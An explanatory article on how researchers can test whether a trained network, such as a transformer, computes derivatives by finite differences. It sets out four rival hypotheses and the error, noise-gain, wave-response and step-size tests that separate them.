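# Testing whether a neural network implements a known numerical algorithm

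## Derivatives, finite differences and the question asked of the network

A neural network can learn to continue a series of measurements, or to write down the equation behind them, without a programmer choosing its method. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how such models learn but not what they learn. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what a trained network has learned by studying the computations inside it. Numerical tasks suit this work well because numerical analysts have long known good algorithms for many of them and can state exactly how those algorithms err.

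One such task is differentiation. Suppose a network receives samples of a changing quantity and performs a task for which the rate of change is useful. It might compute that rate by subtracting neighbouring samples, as a textbook program would, or its internal states might merely vary with the rate for reasons unrelated to subtraction. Telling these cases apart requires terms from both numerical analysis and machine learning.

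### Estimating a derivative from samples

The derivative of a quantity x at time t, written x'(t), is its instantaneous rate of change, or the slope of its graph at that point. Data sets usually contain values at separate times and no slopes. The spacing between neighbouring samples is the step size, h. The simplest estimate of the slope is the forward difference,

x'(t) ≈ (x(t + h) − x(t)) / h,

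which is the slope of the straight line from the sample at t to the next one. The central difference uses the samples on either side of t:

x'(t) ≈ (x(t + h) − x(t − h)) / (2h).

The forward and central differences are both finite differences, meaning weighted sums of nearby samples divided by a power of the step size. A finite difference's stencil is the set of sample positions it uses and their weights. The forward difference puts −1 on the present sample and +1 on the next. The central difference puts −1/2 on the previous sample, 0 on the present one and +1/2 on the next.

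*Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) compares a stencil to a convolutional neural network, which also slides a small set of weights along its input but learns the weights from data. In *PDE Solvers Should Be Local*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2025) used this similarity to build a network out of learnable stencils. A researcher knows where any differencing would take place in such a network, but the learned weights need not form a derivative. Most networks have no part set aside for differencing.

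Neither formula is exact, even on noiseless data, because the curve bends between samples. A Taylor series expresses x(t + h) as x(t) plus terms in h, h², h³ and so on. A finite difference accounts for the first few terms and drops the rest, which causes truncation error. This error shrinks roughly in proportion to h^p, where p is the formula's order of accuracy. The forward difference has order 1 and the central difference order 2. The function e^t, for instance, has slope 1 at t = 0. With h = 0.1, the forward difference gives 1.0517 and the central difference 1.0017; with h = 0.01, they give 1.0050 and 1.00002. Cutting the step tenfold reduces the first error about tenfold and the second about a hundredfold.

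### Differential equations and solvers

A differential equation relates a quantity's rate of change to its current value. In the simplest form, x' = f(x), the function f gives the rate of change for each value of x. For instance, x' = −kx describes radioactive decay, in which material disappears at a rate proportional to the amount left. A solution is a trajectory x(t) that starts from a given value and satisfies the equation at every moment.

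Few equations of practical interest have solutions that anyone can write as a formula, so scientists use numerical solvers, programs that approximate the trajectory at separate times. Köhler (2026), in *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back*, gives the explicit Euler step as the simplest case. The solver evaluates f at the current value, multiplies by the step size, and adds the result:

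x(t + h) = x(t) + h · f(x(t)).

A solver therefore goes from an equation to samples, whereas a finite difference goes from samples to slopes. Rearranging the Euler step gives (x(t + h) − x(t)) / h = f(x(t)), so the forward difference of Euler-generated data returns f exactly. Training a network on such data would reward a forward difference unusually strongly because of how the data were generated, not because of the system they describe. This concern applies to trained solvers generally. *Numerical Neural Operator* (2026) examines whether a network trained on simulated data approximates the true solution, the training data, or the numerical scheme that produced the data, with the working hypothesis that it may be the scheme.

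### Inside a transformer

The transformer is the type of neural network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and researchers also train it on purely numerical series. Its input is a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of one. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues, 2025), each token is one observation of a system sampled at a fixed interval, and the network predicts the next observation. Other designs divide the number line into bins and give each bin its own token.

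The network turns every token into a list of numbers, its hidden state, and then updates all the hidden states in a series of layers. Each layer consists of attention and a small feed-forward network. Attention lets a position draw on other positions by forming a weighted average of linearly transformed hidden states, with weights that depend on the states' contents. The feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. Both parts add their output to the hidden state instead of overwriting it, so, as Barez and colleagues explain, the hidden state at any depth equals the original input vector plus everything the layers have added so far.

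A finite difference needs weights of opposite sign, but attention weights are never negative and always sum to one. Duthé and colleagues show that a single attention head (a unit that computes one weighted average), with no other route for information, cannot represent a rule that adds some past values and subtracts others. When the true dynamics require such a rule, the head's predictions are too smooth. An ordinary transformer can do the subtraction with a second head or with the path that carries the current token past attention. A forecasting model also cannot compute the forward difference at the latest sample, because the next sample does not exist yet. The closest available substitute is the forward difference from one step earlier.

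A probe is a small model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict some quantity, such as the slope, from the network's hidden states. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain that information, but the network may not use it.

An intervention replaces part of the hidden state, for instance with the matching part from a run on a different input, and lets the network finish its computation. If the output changes as a hypothesis predicts, the replaced part played a causal role in the output.

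The two tools can disagree completely. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a small network to predict the next state of a pendulum. A linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy from the hidden layer with an R² (share of variance explained) of 1.00. They then overwrote the energy component with its value from another state. The change in the predicted next state had a correlation of −0.01 with the change in energy. Energy is not a derivative, and Liao and Cao acknowledge that overwriting a single component can miss copies elsewhere. But a researcher who moves from "the slope is decodable" to "the network differentiates" makes the same inference that failed here.

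### Four rival hypotheses

Suppose that a probe recovers the slope accurately from some layer of a transformer. At least four explanations fit:

- (A) The network computes a fixed finite difference, with the same few weights on neighbouring samples whatever the data.
- (B) The network estimates the derivative in another way, such as by fitting a smooth curve through many samples and taking the slope of the curve.
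- (C) The network identifies the governing equation and reads the slope off that, by evaluating f at the present value.
- (D) The network holds only a derivative proxy, a quantity that correlates with the derivative on the test data but does not come from differencing samples.

Hypothesis B covers many established numerical methods. In the spectral method that Köhler describes, a program decomposes a periodic signal into waves, multiplies each wave by a factor proportional to its frequency, and reassembles the signal. Every sample contributes to every slope, and the answer is exact for a signal without very high frequencies. Hypotheses A and B are less distinct than their labels suggest, because fitting a parabola through three equally spaced samples and taking its slope at the middle one gives exactly the central difference. A short stencil with fixed weights distinguishes A, and a researcher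 can try to measure both properties. A fingerprint of an algorithm is a measurable property that follows from that algorithm but not from its stated rivals.

Hypothesis C is easiest to see in the decay equation x' = −kx. The ratio of successive samples of an exact solution is always e^(−kh). A network could compute k from that ratio and multiply the present value by −k. This would give the slope with no truncation error and without subtracting one sample from another. If every series in the training data has the same k, the network does not need to use the ratio, because training can build the constant into its weights.

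### Values that stand in for derivatives

The decay equation also shows why a successful probe proves so little, since the probe can recover the slope even if the network never computes a difference. Whenever a system obeys x' = f(x) with one fixed f, the slope is a function of the present value, which is in the input. If f is a straight line, as it is for decay, a linear probe on a hidden state that merely copies x will recover the slope perfectly. If f is curved, a copy of x is not enough, but a linear probe can construct f from the outputs of a layer that applies enough different nonlinear functions to its input.

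Varying the equation between series only partly separates the slope from the present value. Suppose k varies uniformly from 0.5 to 1.5 and the present value varies independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The value no longer determines the slope, but a probe with access only to the value still reaches an R² of 0.75. An experimenter who expected an R² of zero from a network that computes no derivatives could easily mistake this result for evidence that the network computes them.

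The other standard trap is oscillating data. For a sine wave x = A sin(ωt + φ), the second derivative is x'' = −ω²x. If all the waves in a data set have the same frequency, the second derivative is just the value times a constant, so a probe for acceleration is also a probe for position. The first derivative equals −ω times the value a quarter of a period earlier, so an attention head that copies the sample from that time carries the exact derivative, up to the constant factor −ω. Mixing frequencies weakens both relationships. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, drew ω from the range 0.5 to 2 for their sine-wave data, so ω² varies sixteenfold and no single multiple of the value gives the second derivative for every wave.

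The same difficulty appears in networks trained on planetary orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 20 billion tokens of orbital data. It predicted trajectories accurately, but when they trained it further to output the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation. Liu and colleagues used simpler orbits and continuous coordinates instead of bins, and varied the context length (the number of past positions the network receives). With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the geometric parameters of the elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998, and the force with about 0.9. With 2 positions, the probes recovered the force better than the geometric parameters, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force. Liu and colleagues conclude that the long-context network fits an ellipse and continues it, as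 Kepler might have done, while the short-context network computes forces, as Newton would.

Force divided by mass is acceleration, the second derivative of position. A researcher who had probed the long-context network only for force would have found an R² of 0.9 and might well have reported that the network computes accelerations, although curve fitting, a form of hypothesis B, is the better-supported account. The short-context network cannot have obtained the force by finite differences, because estimating a second derivative that way takes at least three positions and this network receives two. It could have obtained the force from the present position, because in these data the gravitational pull depends on position alone and follows the same law in every orbit. That is hypothesis C, with the equation stored in the weights, unless the force is a by-product that the prediction never uses,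 in which case it is hypothesis D. The probes cannot distinguish between those two, and Liu and colleagues list the reliance on linear probes among their study's limitations.

### Same function, different algorithm

Two programs can compute the same function by different algorithms, so even a perfect match between a network's output and a finite difference would not show which algorithm the network uses. One program might subtract x(t − h) from x(t + h) and divide by 2h. Another might compute the slope from the previous sample to the present one, then the slope from the present sample to the next, and average the two. The present sample cancels, so the programs give the same answer on every input, apart from rounding. They differ in their intermediates, the quantities computed between input and output, because only the second program computes the two one-sided slopes. Barez and colleagues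 draw the corresponding distinction between behavioural interpretability, which studies a model through its inputs and outputs, and mechanistic interpretability, which examines the computation between them. Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a physical system to implement an algorithm, but on any account that separates these two programs, a researcher has to look inside the network for the one-sided slopes.

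## What a finite difference predicts about error, weights and noise

Hypotheses A to D mostly describe different functions, so a researcher can usually distinguish them by their outputs. A fixed finite difference makes errors of a predictable size, gives each sample a fixed weight, and multiplies noise by a factor that follows from the weights. A researcher can calculate all of this before running a network. These predictions apply to any candidate for the slope, whether the network outputs it or a probe reads it from a hidden state. However, if a hidden state merely holds copies of neighbouring samples, a linear probe can subtract them, and the measured stencil then belongs to the probe rather than to the network.

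Four estimators will serve as examples. Two are the forward and central differences. The five-point central difference reaches one position further on each side:

x'(t) ≈ (x(t − 2h) − 8x(t − h) + 8x(t + h) − x(t + 2h)) / (12h).

The least-squares slope covers the same five positions. It is the slope of the straight line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the samples:

x'(t) ≈ (−2x(t − 2h) − x(t − h) + x(t + h) + 2x(t + 2h)) / (10h).

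Like the parabola through three samples, this fit falls under both hypothesis A and hypothesis B.

### Truncation error and order

All four estimators have the form (1/h) Σ wⱼ x(t + jh), where j counts positions from the present sample and wⱼ is the weight at position j. The Taylor series for each sample is

x(t + jh) = x + jh·x' + (jh)²/2·x'' + (jh)³/6·x''' + …,

with x and its derivatives taken at t. Substituting this into the weighted sum and collecting terms gives

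estimate = (1/h)(Σ wⱼ)·x + (Σ j wⱼ)·x' + (h/2)(Σ j² wⱼ)·x'' + (h²/6)(Σ j³ wⱼ)·x''' + …

To estimate the slope, the weights must satisfy Σ wⱼ = 0, which removes the value itself, and Σ j wⱼ = 1, which gives the slope a coefficient of 1. The next nonzero sum Σ jᵏ wⱼ determines the leading error. For the forward difference, Σ j² wⱼ = 1, so the error is (h/2)x'' and the order is 1. For the central difference, Σ j² wⱼ = 0 and Σ j³ wⱼ = 1, so the error is (h²/6)x''' and the order is 2. For the five-point formula, the sums for k = 2, 3 and 4 are zero and Σ j⁵ wⱼ = −4, so the error is −(h⁴/30) times the fifth derivative.

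*A Taxonomy of Numerical Differentiation Methods* (Komarov, van Breugel and Kutz, 2025) uses these conditions to choose the weights. With S sample positions, S conditions can be solved for the S weights, and the resulting first-derivative formula has order at least S − 1. The least-squares slope, whose weights are not chosen this way, uses five positions but has only order 2 because Σ j³ wⱼ = 3.4. Its leading error is therefore (3.4h²/6)x''', which is 3.4 times that of the central difference.

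For x(t) = sin t at t = 1, the true slope is cos 1 ≈ 0.5403. With h = 0.1, the forward difference gives (0.8912 − 0.8415)/0.1 ≈ 0.497, an error of about 0.043. The table lists the absolute error of each estimator at two step sizes and the noise gain derived below.

| Estimator | Leading error | Error, h = 0.1 | Error, h = 0.05 | Ratio | Noise gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | (h/2)x'' | 0.043 | 0.021 | 2.02 | 1.41/h |
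| Central | (h²/6)x''' | 9.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.00 | 0.71/h |
| Five-point central | −(h⁴/30)x⁽⁵⁾ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 15.99 | 0.95/h |
| Least-squares slope | (17h²/30)x''' | 3.1 × 10⁻³ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.99 | 0.32/h |

If the error is proportional to h^p, halving the step h divides the error by 2^p, so ratios near 2, 4 and 16 indicate orders 1, 2 and 4. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use the same function and plot the measured errors against the Taylor predictions for steps down to 10⁻⁸.

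The measured order can depend on the test point. At t = 0 the forward and central differences both give sin(h)/h, because sin(0) = 0 and sin(−h) = −sin(h). A researcher who tested only that point would find order 2 for both. Averaging over many points avoids this coincidence.

An error floor also distorts the ratio. Suppose a network computes a central difference and adds an error of 0.001 that does not depend on the step. The total errors in the sine example become 0.0019 and 0.0012, their ratio is 1.55, and the apparent order is 0.6. With steps of 0.8 and 0.4, the truncation error dominates and the ratio rises to 3.7. Fairly coarse steps can therefore be more informative than fine ones when testing a trained network.

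Even a clean ratio of 4 would not identify the method, since the central difference and the least-squares slope both produce it. The size of the error helps only if the researcher knows which samples the network uses. A central difference between the samples at t − 2h and t + 2h has 4 times the leading error of the ordinary central difference and a noise gain of 0.35/h. If the measurement is imprecise, it could be mistaken for the least-squares slope, which has 3.4 times the leading error of the ordinary central difference and a noise gain of 0.32/h.

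The positions and the order together do not fix the weights either. Brambley's *Optimized finite-difference (DRP) schemes perform poorly for decaying or growing oscillations* discusses seven-point stencils that acoustics researchers designed with order 4, although seven points allow order 6. The designers used the remaining freedom to make the formula more accurate on waves of moderate frequency. Training likewise reduces error on the training data rather than in the limit of small steps, so a network may well end up with weights that appear in no textbook.

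### Exactness on polynomials

The order can also be tested without shrinking the step. A finite difference formula of order p gives the exact slope of every polynomial up to degree p, because the higher derivatives in its error terms are all zero. Fornberg (1998), in *Calculation of Weights in Finite Difference Formulas*, chooses weights that make a formula exact for polynomials of as high a degree as possible. Interpolating the samples with a polynomial and differentiating it gives the same weights.

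The test of the four estimators can use h = 1 and samples of t² and t³ around t = 0, where both functions have slope 0. The samples of t² are 4, 1, 0, 1, 4. The forward difference gives 1 and the other three give 0. The samples of t³ are −8, −1, 0, 1, 8. The forward and central differences give 1, the five-point formula gives 0, and the least-squares slope gives 3.4. Together, the two sets of results distinguish all four estimators, with gaps wide enough to be visible above a moderate error floor. If the sample values lie outside the network's training range, a smaller step brings them back inside. But it also shrinks the answers on t³ in proportion to h², so the researcher has to balance staying within the training range against keeping the gaps above the error floor.

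Any valid finite difference, whatever its order of accuracy, returns the exact slope of a straight line. A network that gets this slope wrong by more than its error floor is not computing a finite difference on those inputs.

### Noise gain

If each sample carries independent noise with standard deviation σ, the weighted sum has variance σ² Σ wⱼ²/h², because variances of independent quantities add. The noise gain is therefore √(Σ wⱼ²)/h. This is √2/h ≈ 1.41/h for the forward difference and 0.71/h for the central difference, which has two weights of size 1/2. The five-point formula gives √130/(12h) ≈ 0.95/h. The least-squares slope gives √10/(10h) ≈ 0.32/h, less than half the central difference's gain, although the two have the same order.

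A researcher can measure a network's gain by adding fresh noise to the same series many times and recording the spread of the resulting slopes. The noise should be small, because a nonlinear network responds to small changes almost like a linear filter but may not respond that way to large ones.

No estimate from five neighbouring samples can do better than 0.32/h if it handles straight lines correctly. The reason is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

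(Σ j wⱼ)² ≤ (Σ j²)(Σ wⱼ²).

The left side equals 1 for any valid slope estimate. For the positions −2 to 2, Σ j² is 10, so Σ wⱼ² is at least 0.1. The same bound holds for any five consecutive samples because the weights sum to zero. If a network returns correct slopes for straight lines and its noise gain is lower than this bound allows, it must use samples further away. For a line fitted through 101 samples, the gain is 0.0034/h.

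He and Kang (2026), in *PDE Identification Using Noise Adaptive Differentiation in Strong Form (S-IDENT)*, rely on the general version of this fact, which is that a local least-squares fit has the smallest variance among linear estimates that are exact on polynomials up to a given degree. Engineers call these fits Savitzky–Golay filters. Fitting a cubic to five evenly spaced samples, for example, gives the same weights as the five-point central formula.

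How noise changes with the step size separates hypotheses A and B more clearly. A stencil with a fixed number of samples has a gain proportional to 1/h, so halving the step doubles the noise in the slope. If a curve fit instead covers a fixed length of time, halving the step doubles the number of samples in the window and reduces the noise in the slope by a factor of about √2. This agrees with He and Kang's formula, in which the variance is proportional to the sample spacing divided by the cube of the window length. The fit's truncation error also depends on the window length instead of the spacing, so on noiseless data its error barely changes as the step shrinks. A researcher could mistake that for an error floor.

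Some fits use a window whose length depends on the data. He and Kang choose the length from an estimate of the noise. In one of their examples, for a third derivative, the window covered 39 samples without noise, 47 with 1% noise and 61 with 5%. A network that did something similar would spread its weights over more samples as the input became noisier, whereas hypothesis A requires the same weights at every noise level. Adapting in this way, or at least smoothing, should help a network trained on noisy series, since Komarov and colleagues call finite differences "one of the worst choices for real data".

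Hypothesis C's prediction about noise depends on whether the equation is in the network's weights. If it is, the slope is f(x(t)) and noise enters only through the present sample. The gain is |f'(x)|, which does not depend on h and equals 1 for the decay equation x' = −kx with k = 1. If the network instead infers k from the ratio of the last two samples, it has to divide a small difference by h. With k = 1 and h = 0.1, the gain is about 12.8. A finite difference between the same two samples has a gain of 14.1, so a noise test would hardly distinguish this version of hypothesis C from hypothesis A.

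### The best step size under noise

Truncation error shrinks with the step and the effect of noise grows, so each finite difference has a step size at which their sum is smallest. Write the sum as a·h^p + b/h, where b is σ times the square root of Σ wⱼ². Setting its derivative with respect to h to zero gives

h = (b/(p·a))^(1/(p+1)).

Jordan, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromorphic architectures as numerical solvers for computational neuroscience*, obtain the same formula for differential-equation solvers, with hardware rounding error in place of noise. For the central difference in the sine example, a = cos(1)/6 ≈ 0.090 and p = 2. With σ = 0.001, b ≈ 0.00071 and the best step is about 0.16. At that step, noise contributes twice as much error as truncation, and the total error is 0.0067.

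The best h depends a little on how "best" is defined. *On the Numerical Performance of Derivative-Free Optimization Methods Based on Finite-Difference Approximations* (2021) uses h = (3σ/M)^(1/3), where M is the size of the third derivative. This formula minimises the mean squared error and gives 0.18 here. The curve is so flat near its minimum that the root-mean-square error at 0.16 is less than 3% above its lowest value, so an experiment that locates the minimum between 0.15 and 0.2 is precise enough.

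The other estimators have their smallest errors at different steps, about 0.06 for the forward difference, 0.08 for the least-squares slope and 0.42 for the five-point formula. Given the same noise, the least-squares slope at its best step covers 0.32 units of time, almost exactly as much as the central difference at its own best step, but it samples that interval more densely.

The formula needs the noise level and a higher derivative of the function. *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* (2021) points out that these are often unavailable in practice, but a researcher testing a network generates the data and so knows both. For any method of order 2 with fixed weights, the step that minimizes the error grows as the cube root of the noise, so eight times the noise should double it. A network that evaluates a stored equation, or holds a copy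 of the present value, has no such minimum because its noise does not grow as the step shrinks.

### Response to waves

Feeding in waves of different frequencies gives a fuller picture than the order or the noise gain. The algebra is simplest for the complex wave e^(iωt), whose real and imaginary parts are cos ωt and sin ωt. Its exact derivative is iω·e^(iωt). Any linear method that treats all times alike also returns the same wave multiplied by a complex number, the method's Fourier symbol. For the central difference the symbol is

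(e^(iωh) − e^(−iωh))/(2h) = i sin(ωh)/h.

Texts on waves in space use k instead of ω, so this becomes i sin(kh)/h. The table below gives the symbols and the fraction of the true slope that each estimator returns at three frequencies.

| Method | Fourier symbol | 8 samples per period | 4 samples per period | 3 samples per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact derivative | iω | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Forward (size only) | (e^(iωh) − 1)/h | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
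| Central | i sin(ωh)/h | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Five-point central | i(8 sin ωh − sin 2ωh)/(6h) | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Least-squares slope | i(sin ωh + 2 sin 2ωh)/(5h) | 0.69 | 0.13 | −0.08 |

The forward difference looks surprisingly good because the table omits its phase error. It returns a wave shifted by half a step because it actually estimates the slope midway between two samples. On a wave with three samples per period, the least-squares slope has the wrong sign. The central difference keeps the correct sign at every frequency below the highest that the samples can represent, which is two samples per period. At that frequency, the samples alternate between +1 and −1. Every symmetric stencil then returns zero, while the forward difference returns −2/h at a sample of +1.

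The order of a method depends only on its symbol near frequency zero. He and Kang show that the conditions on the sums Σ j^m wⱼ are equivalent to conditions on the derivatives of the symbol at frequency zero. The noise gain is the root-mean-square size of the symbol over all frequencies, because independent noise contains every frequency equally. A method can therefore match the central difference at low frequencies but have a quite different noise gain, as the least-squares slope does.

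The symbol of a purely linear network can be computed directly from its weights. Reeger (2026), in *Observations on Recurrent Loss in the Neural Network Model*, built such a network so that one pass exactly reproduces a stencil combined with a standard time-stepping method. The standard tools for analysing numerical stability then apply to the trained weights. A transformer is not linear, so a researcher has to feed in waves and measure its response. The researcher must also check that doubling a wave doubles the response, and that the response to two waves together is the sum of the responses to each. If either check fails badly, the network has no Fourier symbol on those inputs and is not applying a fixed stencil to them.

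Brambley notes that the formula for symmetric stencils still holds when the frequency is complex, so it also covers waves that grow or decay. For a decaying exponential e^(−kt), the central difference gives a slope that is too steep by the factor sinh(kh)/(kh). At kh = 1, this slope is 18% too steep and the least-squares slope is 69% too steep, while the five-point formula is 4% too shallow and the forward difference 37% too shallow. Hypothesis C, with the right equation, predicts no error, so coarsely sampled decay is a good input for distinguishing hypotheses A and C.

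Decaying waves also reveal when a stencil has been tuned to steady waves, whether by its designers or by training. In Brambley's comparison, a standard seven-point stencil of order 6 needs 6.1 samples per wavelength for 1% accuracy, using a generalised wavelength that accounts for growth and decay. One tuned stencil needs only 4.9 on steady waves, but up to 7.2 when the amplitude changes.

### Uneven spacing

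The weights so far depend on the samples being evenly spaced. Suppose instead that the previous sample lies a distance a before t and the next one a distance b after it. The same conditions on the weights give

x'(t) ≈ −b/(a(a + b))·x(t − a) + (b − a)/(ab)·x(t) + a/(b(a + b))·x(t + b).

When a = b = h, this is the central difference. Otherwise, the present sample has a non-zero weight and the leading error is (ab/6)x'''.

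Let a = 0.1 and b = 0.2. The correct weights are −6.67, 5 and 1.67, but a fixed filter built for steps of 0.1 still uses −5, 0 and 5. On a straight line of slope 1, the fixed filter gives 1.5. On the sine at t = 1, where the true derivative is 0.540, it gives 0.744 and the correct weights give 0.539. A compromise is to subtract the outer samples and divide by the actual time between them, 0.3. This gives the correct slope for straight lines and 0.496 on the sine, an error of the size expected from a first-order method. A researcher can therefore use these two inputs to tell whether a network ignores the spacing, corrects only the denominator, or recomputes the weights.

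Fornberg's algorithm computes correct weights for any number of samples at any distinct positions, so a finite difference can handle unevenly spaced data. Uneven spacing therefore tests only the claim that the weights are fixed. The test makes sense only if the network receives the sample times as input, because otherwise it cannot correct for the spacing, whichever method it uses.

### When only past samples are available

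At its latest sample a forecasting transformer is limited to one-sided formulas, which at equal order are worse than central ones. The backward difference (x(t) − x(t − h))/h has order 1. With one more sample, order 2 is possible:

x'(t) ≈ (3x(t) − 4x(t − h) + x(t − 2h)) / (2h).

The three-point one-sided difference has a leading error of −(h²/3)x''', which is twice the size of the central difference's and opposite in sign. Its noise gain is 2.55/h, 3.6 times that of the central difference. Fornberg lists a one-sided formula of order 4 that uses five samples with weights 25/12, −4, 3, −4/3 and 1/4, starting from the latest. Its noise gain is 5.58/h, nearly six times that of the five-point central formula.

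Smoothing reduces the penalty but does not remove it. A parabola fitted to the last five samples gives the slope at the latest one with order 2 and a gain of 1.12/h. Schmid, Rath and Diebold (2022), in *Why and How Savitzky−Golay Filters Should Be Replaced*, warn that fits of this kind tend to produce artefacts near the ends of the data, especially for derivatives. This warning applies to forecasting models because their latest sample is always at the end of the data.

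With one-sided data, it is also important to specify the time at which the network is supposed to estimate the slope. The difference (x(t) − x(t − h))/h estimates the slope at t with order 1, but it estimates the slope at t − h/2 with order 2, because it is a central difference around that point with half the step. Similarly, (x(t) − x(t − 2h))/(2h) has order 2 only as an estimate of the slope at t − h. An experimenter who compares a hidden state with the slope at a single time could assign the wrong order to a network that computes one of these differences. Comparing it with the slopes at t, t − h/2 and t − h guards against this.

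### Inputs that separate the rivals

The weights are the most direct evidence for a stencil. Changing one sample by a small amount δ changes a finite difference by δ times that sample's weight divided by h, so a researcher can recover the weights one position at a time. The sample at t + 2h is especially useful for telling formulas apart. With h = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, changing it leaves the forward and central differences unchanged, lowers the five-point estimate by 0.008, and raises the least-squares slope by 0.02. In a model limited to past samples, the corresponding change is to x(t − 2h), which leaves the backward difference unchanged and raises the three-sample estimate by 0.05.

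Changing the present sample by δ tests hypothesis C. The symmetric stencils give that sample no weight, so their output stays the same. The backward difference changes by δ/h, which is 0.1 for the same δ. The output of a network that evaluates a stored decay equation with k = 1 changes by −0.01, regardless of h.

Changing a single sample puts a small spike into a smooth series, and a network that has only received smooth series may react to the spike in a way that reveals little about its ordinary behaviour. Replacing several samples at once can avoid this. For example, the lines 1 + t and 1 − t have the same present value, at t = 0, but opposite slopes. Any finite difference that spans more than one sample gives +1 for the first line and −1 for the second. A network that computes the slope from the present value alone gives the same answer for both, whether it uses a stored equation or a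 proxy.

Hypothesis C remains possible if the network infers the equation from the series, since it may infer a different one for each line. A researcher can test this version with a series that decays at rate k = 0.5 for a long stretch and ends with the samples 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 at steps of 0.1. The backward difference and the three-sample formula both give −1. A network that infers k from the older samples and multiplies it by the present value gives −0.5. A fit over a long window gives a slope that depends on the window's length. The researcher can also keep the last few samples and replace everything before them. A short stencil then gives the same slope as before, but a long fit generally does not.

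The table below lists the predictions for a network with a small error floor. The samples are evenly spaced except in the last column, where the network also receives the sample times. In the row for hypothesis D, the proxy is a copy of a single sample.

| Hypothesis | Smaller step size, no noise | Weights on the samples | Noise gain | Uneven spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fixed finite difference | Error falls as h^p until it reaches the floor. **Same as B** if B fits a fixed number of samples. | A few neighbours have non-zero weights, which sum to zero and are the same for every input. | Grows as 1/h, by the factor computed from the weights. **Same as B** if B fits a fixed number of samples. | Wrong even on a straight line. |
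| B: another derivative estimate, such as a curve fit | Error falls as h^p for a fixed number of samples, hardly changes for a window of fixed duration, and falls faster than any power of h for a wave fit to smooth periodic data. | Usually many samples have weight, and the weights may spread out as noise increases. **Same as A** for a short polynomial fit. | Grows as 1/h for a fixed number of samples and falls roughly as √h for a line fit of fixed duration. | Correct on a straight line if the fit uses the times. **Same as C** if C infers the equation correctly. |
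| C: slope from the governing equation | No truncation error, so the error stays at the floor. **Same as D** if D's proxy is exact on the test data. | Stored equation: only the present sample counts, with sensitivity f'(x). **Same as D** if D copies the present value. Inferred equation: the weights vary with the series. | Stored equation: constant in h, **same as D**. Equation inferred from two adjacent samples: roughly 1/h, **nearly the same as A**. | Stored equation: no effect, **same as D** if D copies the present value. Inferred equation: correct if the network uses the times. |
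| D: derivative proxy | No fixed power of h. The error depends on how closely the proxy follows the slope in the test data. | Only the copied sample counts, even if it lies far from t. | Constant in h, **same as C** with a stored equation. | No effect on a copy of the present value. A copy from a fixed number of positions back goes wrong, **as in A**. |

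## Scaling tests: how error changes with step size and context length

An order test measures how quickly an error shrinks as the samples move closer together. If a network computes a finite difference of order p, its truncation error is about a·h^p for some constant a, so

log(error) ≈ log a + p·log h.

On a graph with logarithmic axes, the errors lie on a straight line with slope p. Numerical analysts routinely run this test on new solvers. The test is harder to run on a trained network, which has an error floor, a limited training range and often no setting for the step size.

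### Running an order test

The researcher chooses smooth signals with known derivatives, such as sums of sine waves, and fixes the times at which the network has to estimate the derivative. They sample the same signals at several step sizes, each half the previous one, and record the typical error for each.

If a probe supplies the slope, the researcher should train it once and keep its weights fixed across step sizes, apart from the factor 1/h. A probe retrained for each step size can hide the truncation error. On waves of a single frequency, for instance, the central difference is too small by a constant factor at each step size, and a retrained probe would learn to cancel that factor. If the researcher tests the network's forecasts instead of a slope, the error is expected to scale with one higher power of h. For example, adding h times the backward difference to the present value gives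 the forecast 2x(t) − x(t − h), which has an error of about h²x'', although the backward difference has order 1.

The table below continues the earlier example of a network that computes a central difference of sin t at t = 1 and adds a constant error of 0.001.

| Step | Truncation error | Total error | Order from this step and the one above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.0558 | 0.0568 | |
| 0.4 | 0.0143 | 0.0153 | 1.89 |
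| 0.2 | 0.0036 | 0.0046 | 1.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.0009 | 0.0019 | 1.27 |
| 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.0012 | 0.63 |

A line through all five points has slope 1.41, which is not the order of any standard formula. Fitting only the three coarsest steps gives 1.81, and subtracting the error floor from their errors first gives 1.98. The researcher therefore has to measure the floor before fitting the line, using straight-line signals because they produce no truncation error. If the floor error varies randomly from input to input, the researcher should subtract its square from the squared total error.

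Very coarse steps also have to be left out. *Stability and Discretization Error of State Space Model Neural Operators* (2026) reports how the error of one type of neural operator changes with the grid. A neural operator is a network that maps one function to another, such as today's temperature field to tomorrow's, and accepts samples on grids of different resolutions. For slowly varying inputs, the error fell steadily as the grid became finer, but for the fastest oscillations it stayed on a plateau over several coarse grids until the grid could resolve them. The usable steps lie between this plateau and the error floor, and if that range is narrow, the slope is weak evidence of the order.

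### Steps outside the training range

Unlike a textbook formula, a network may work only at the step sizes in its training data. Most of the evidence on this comes from neural operators. Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025), in *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, trained these networks at one resolution and tested them at others. In one experiment they removed the high frequencies from all the data, so a finer grid added samples but no new detail. The networks still made larger errors on the unfamiliar grids, and their predictions contained high frequencies that the data lacked.

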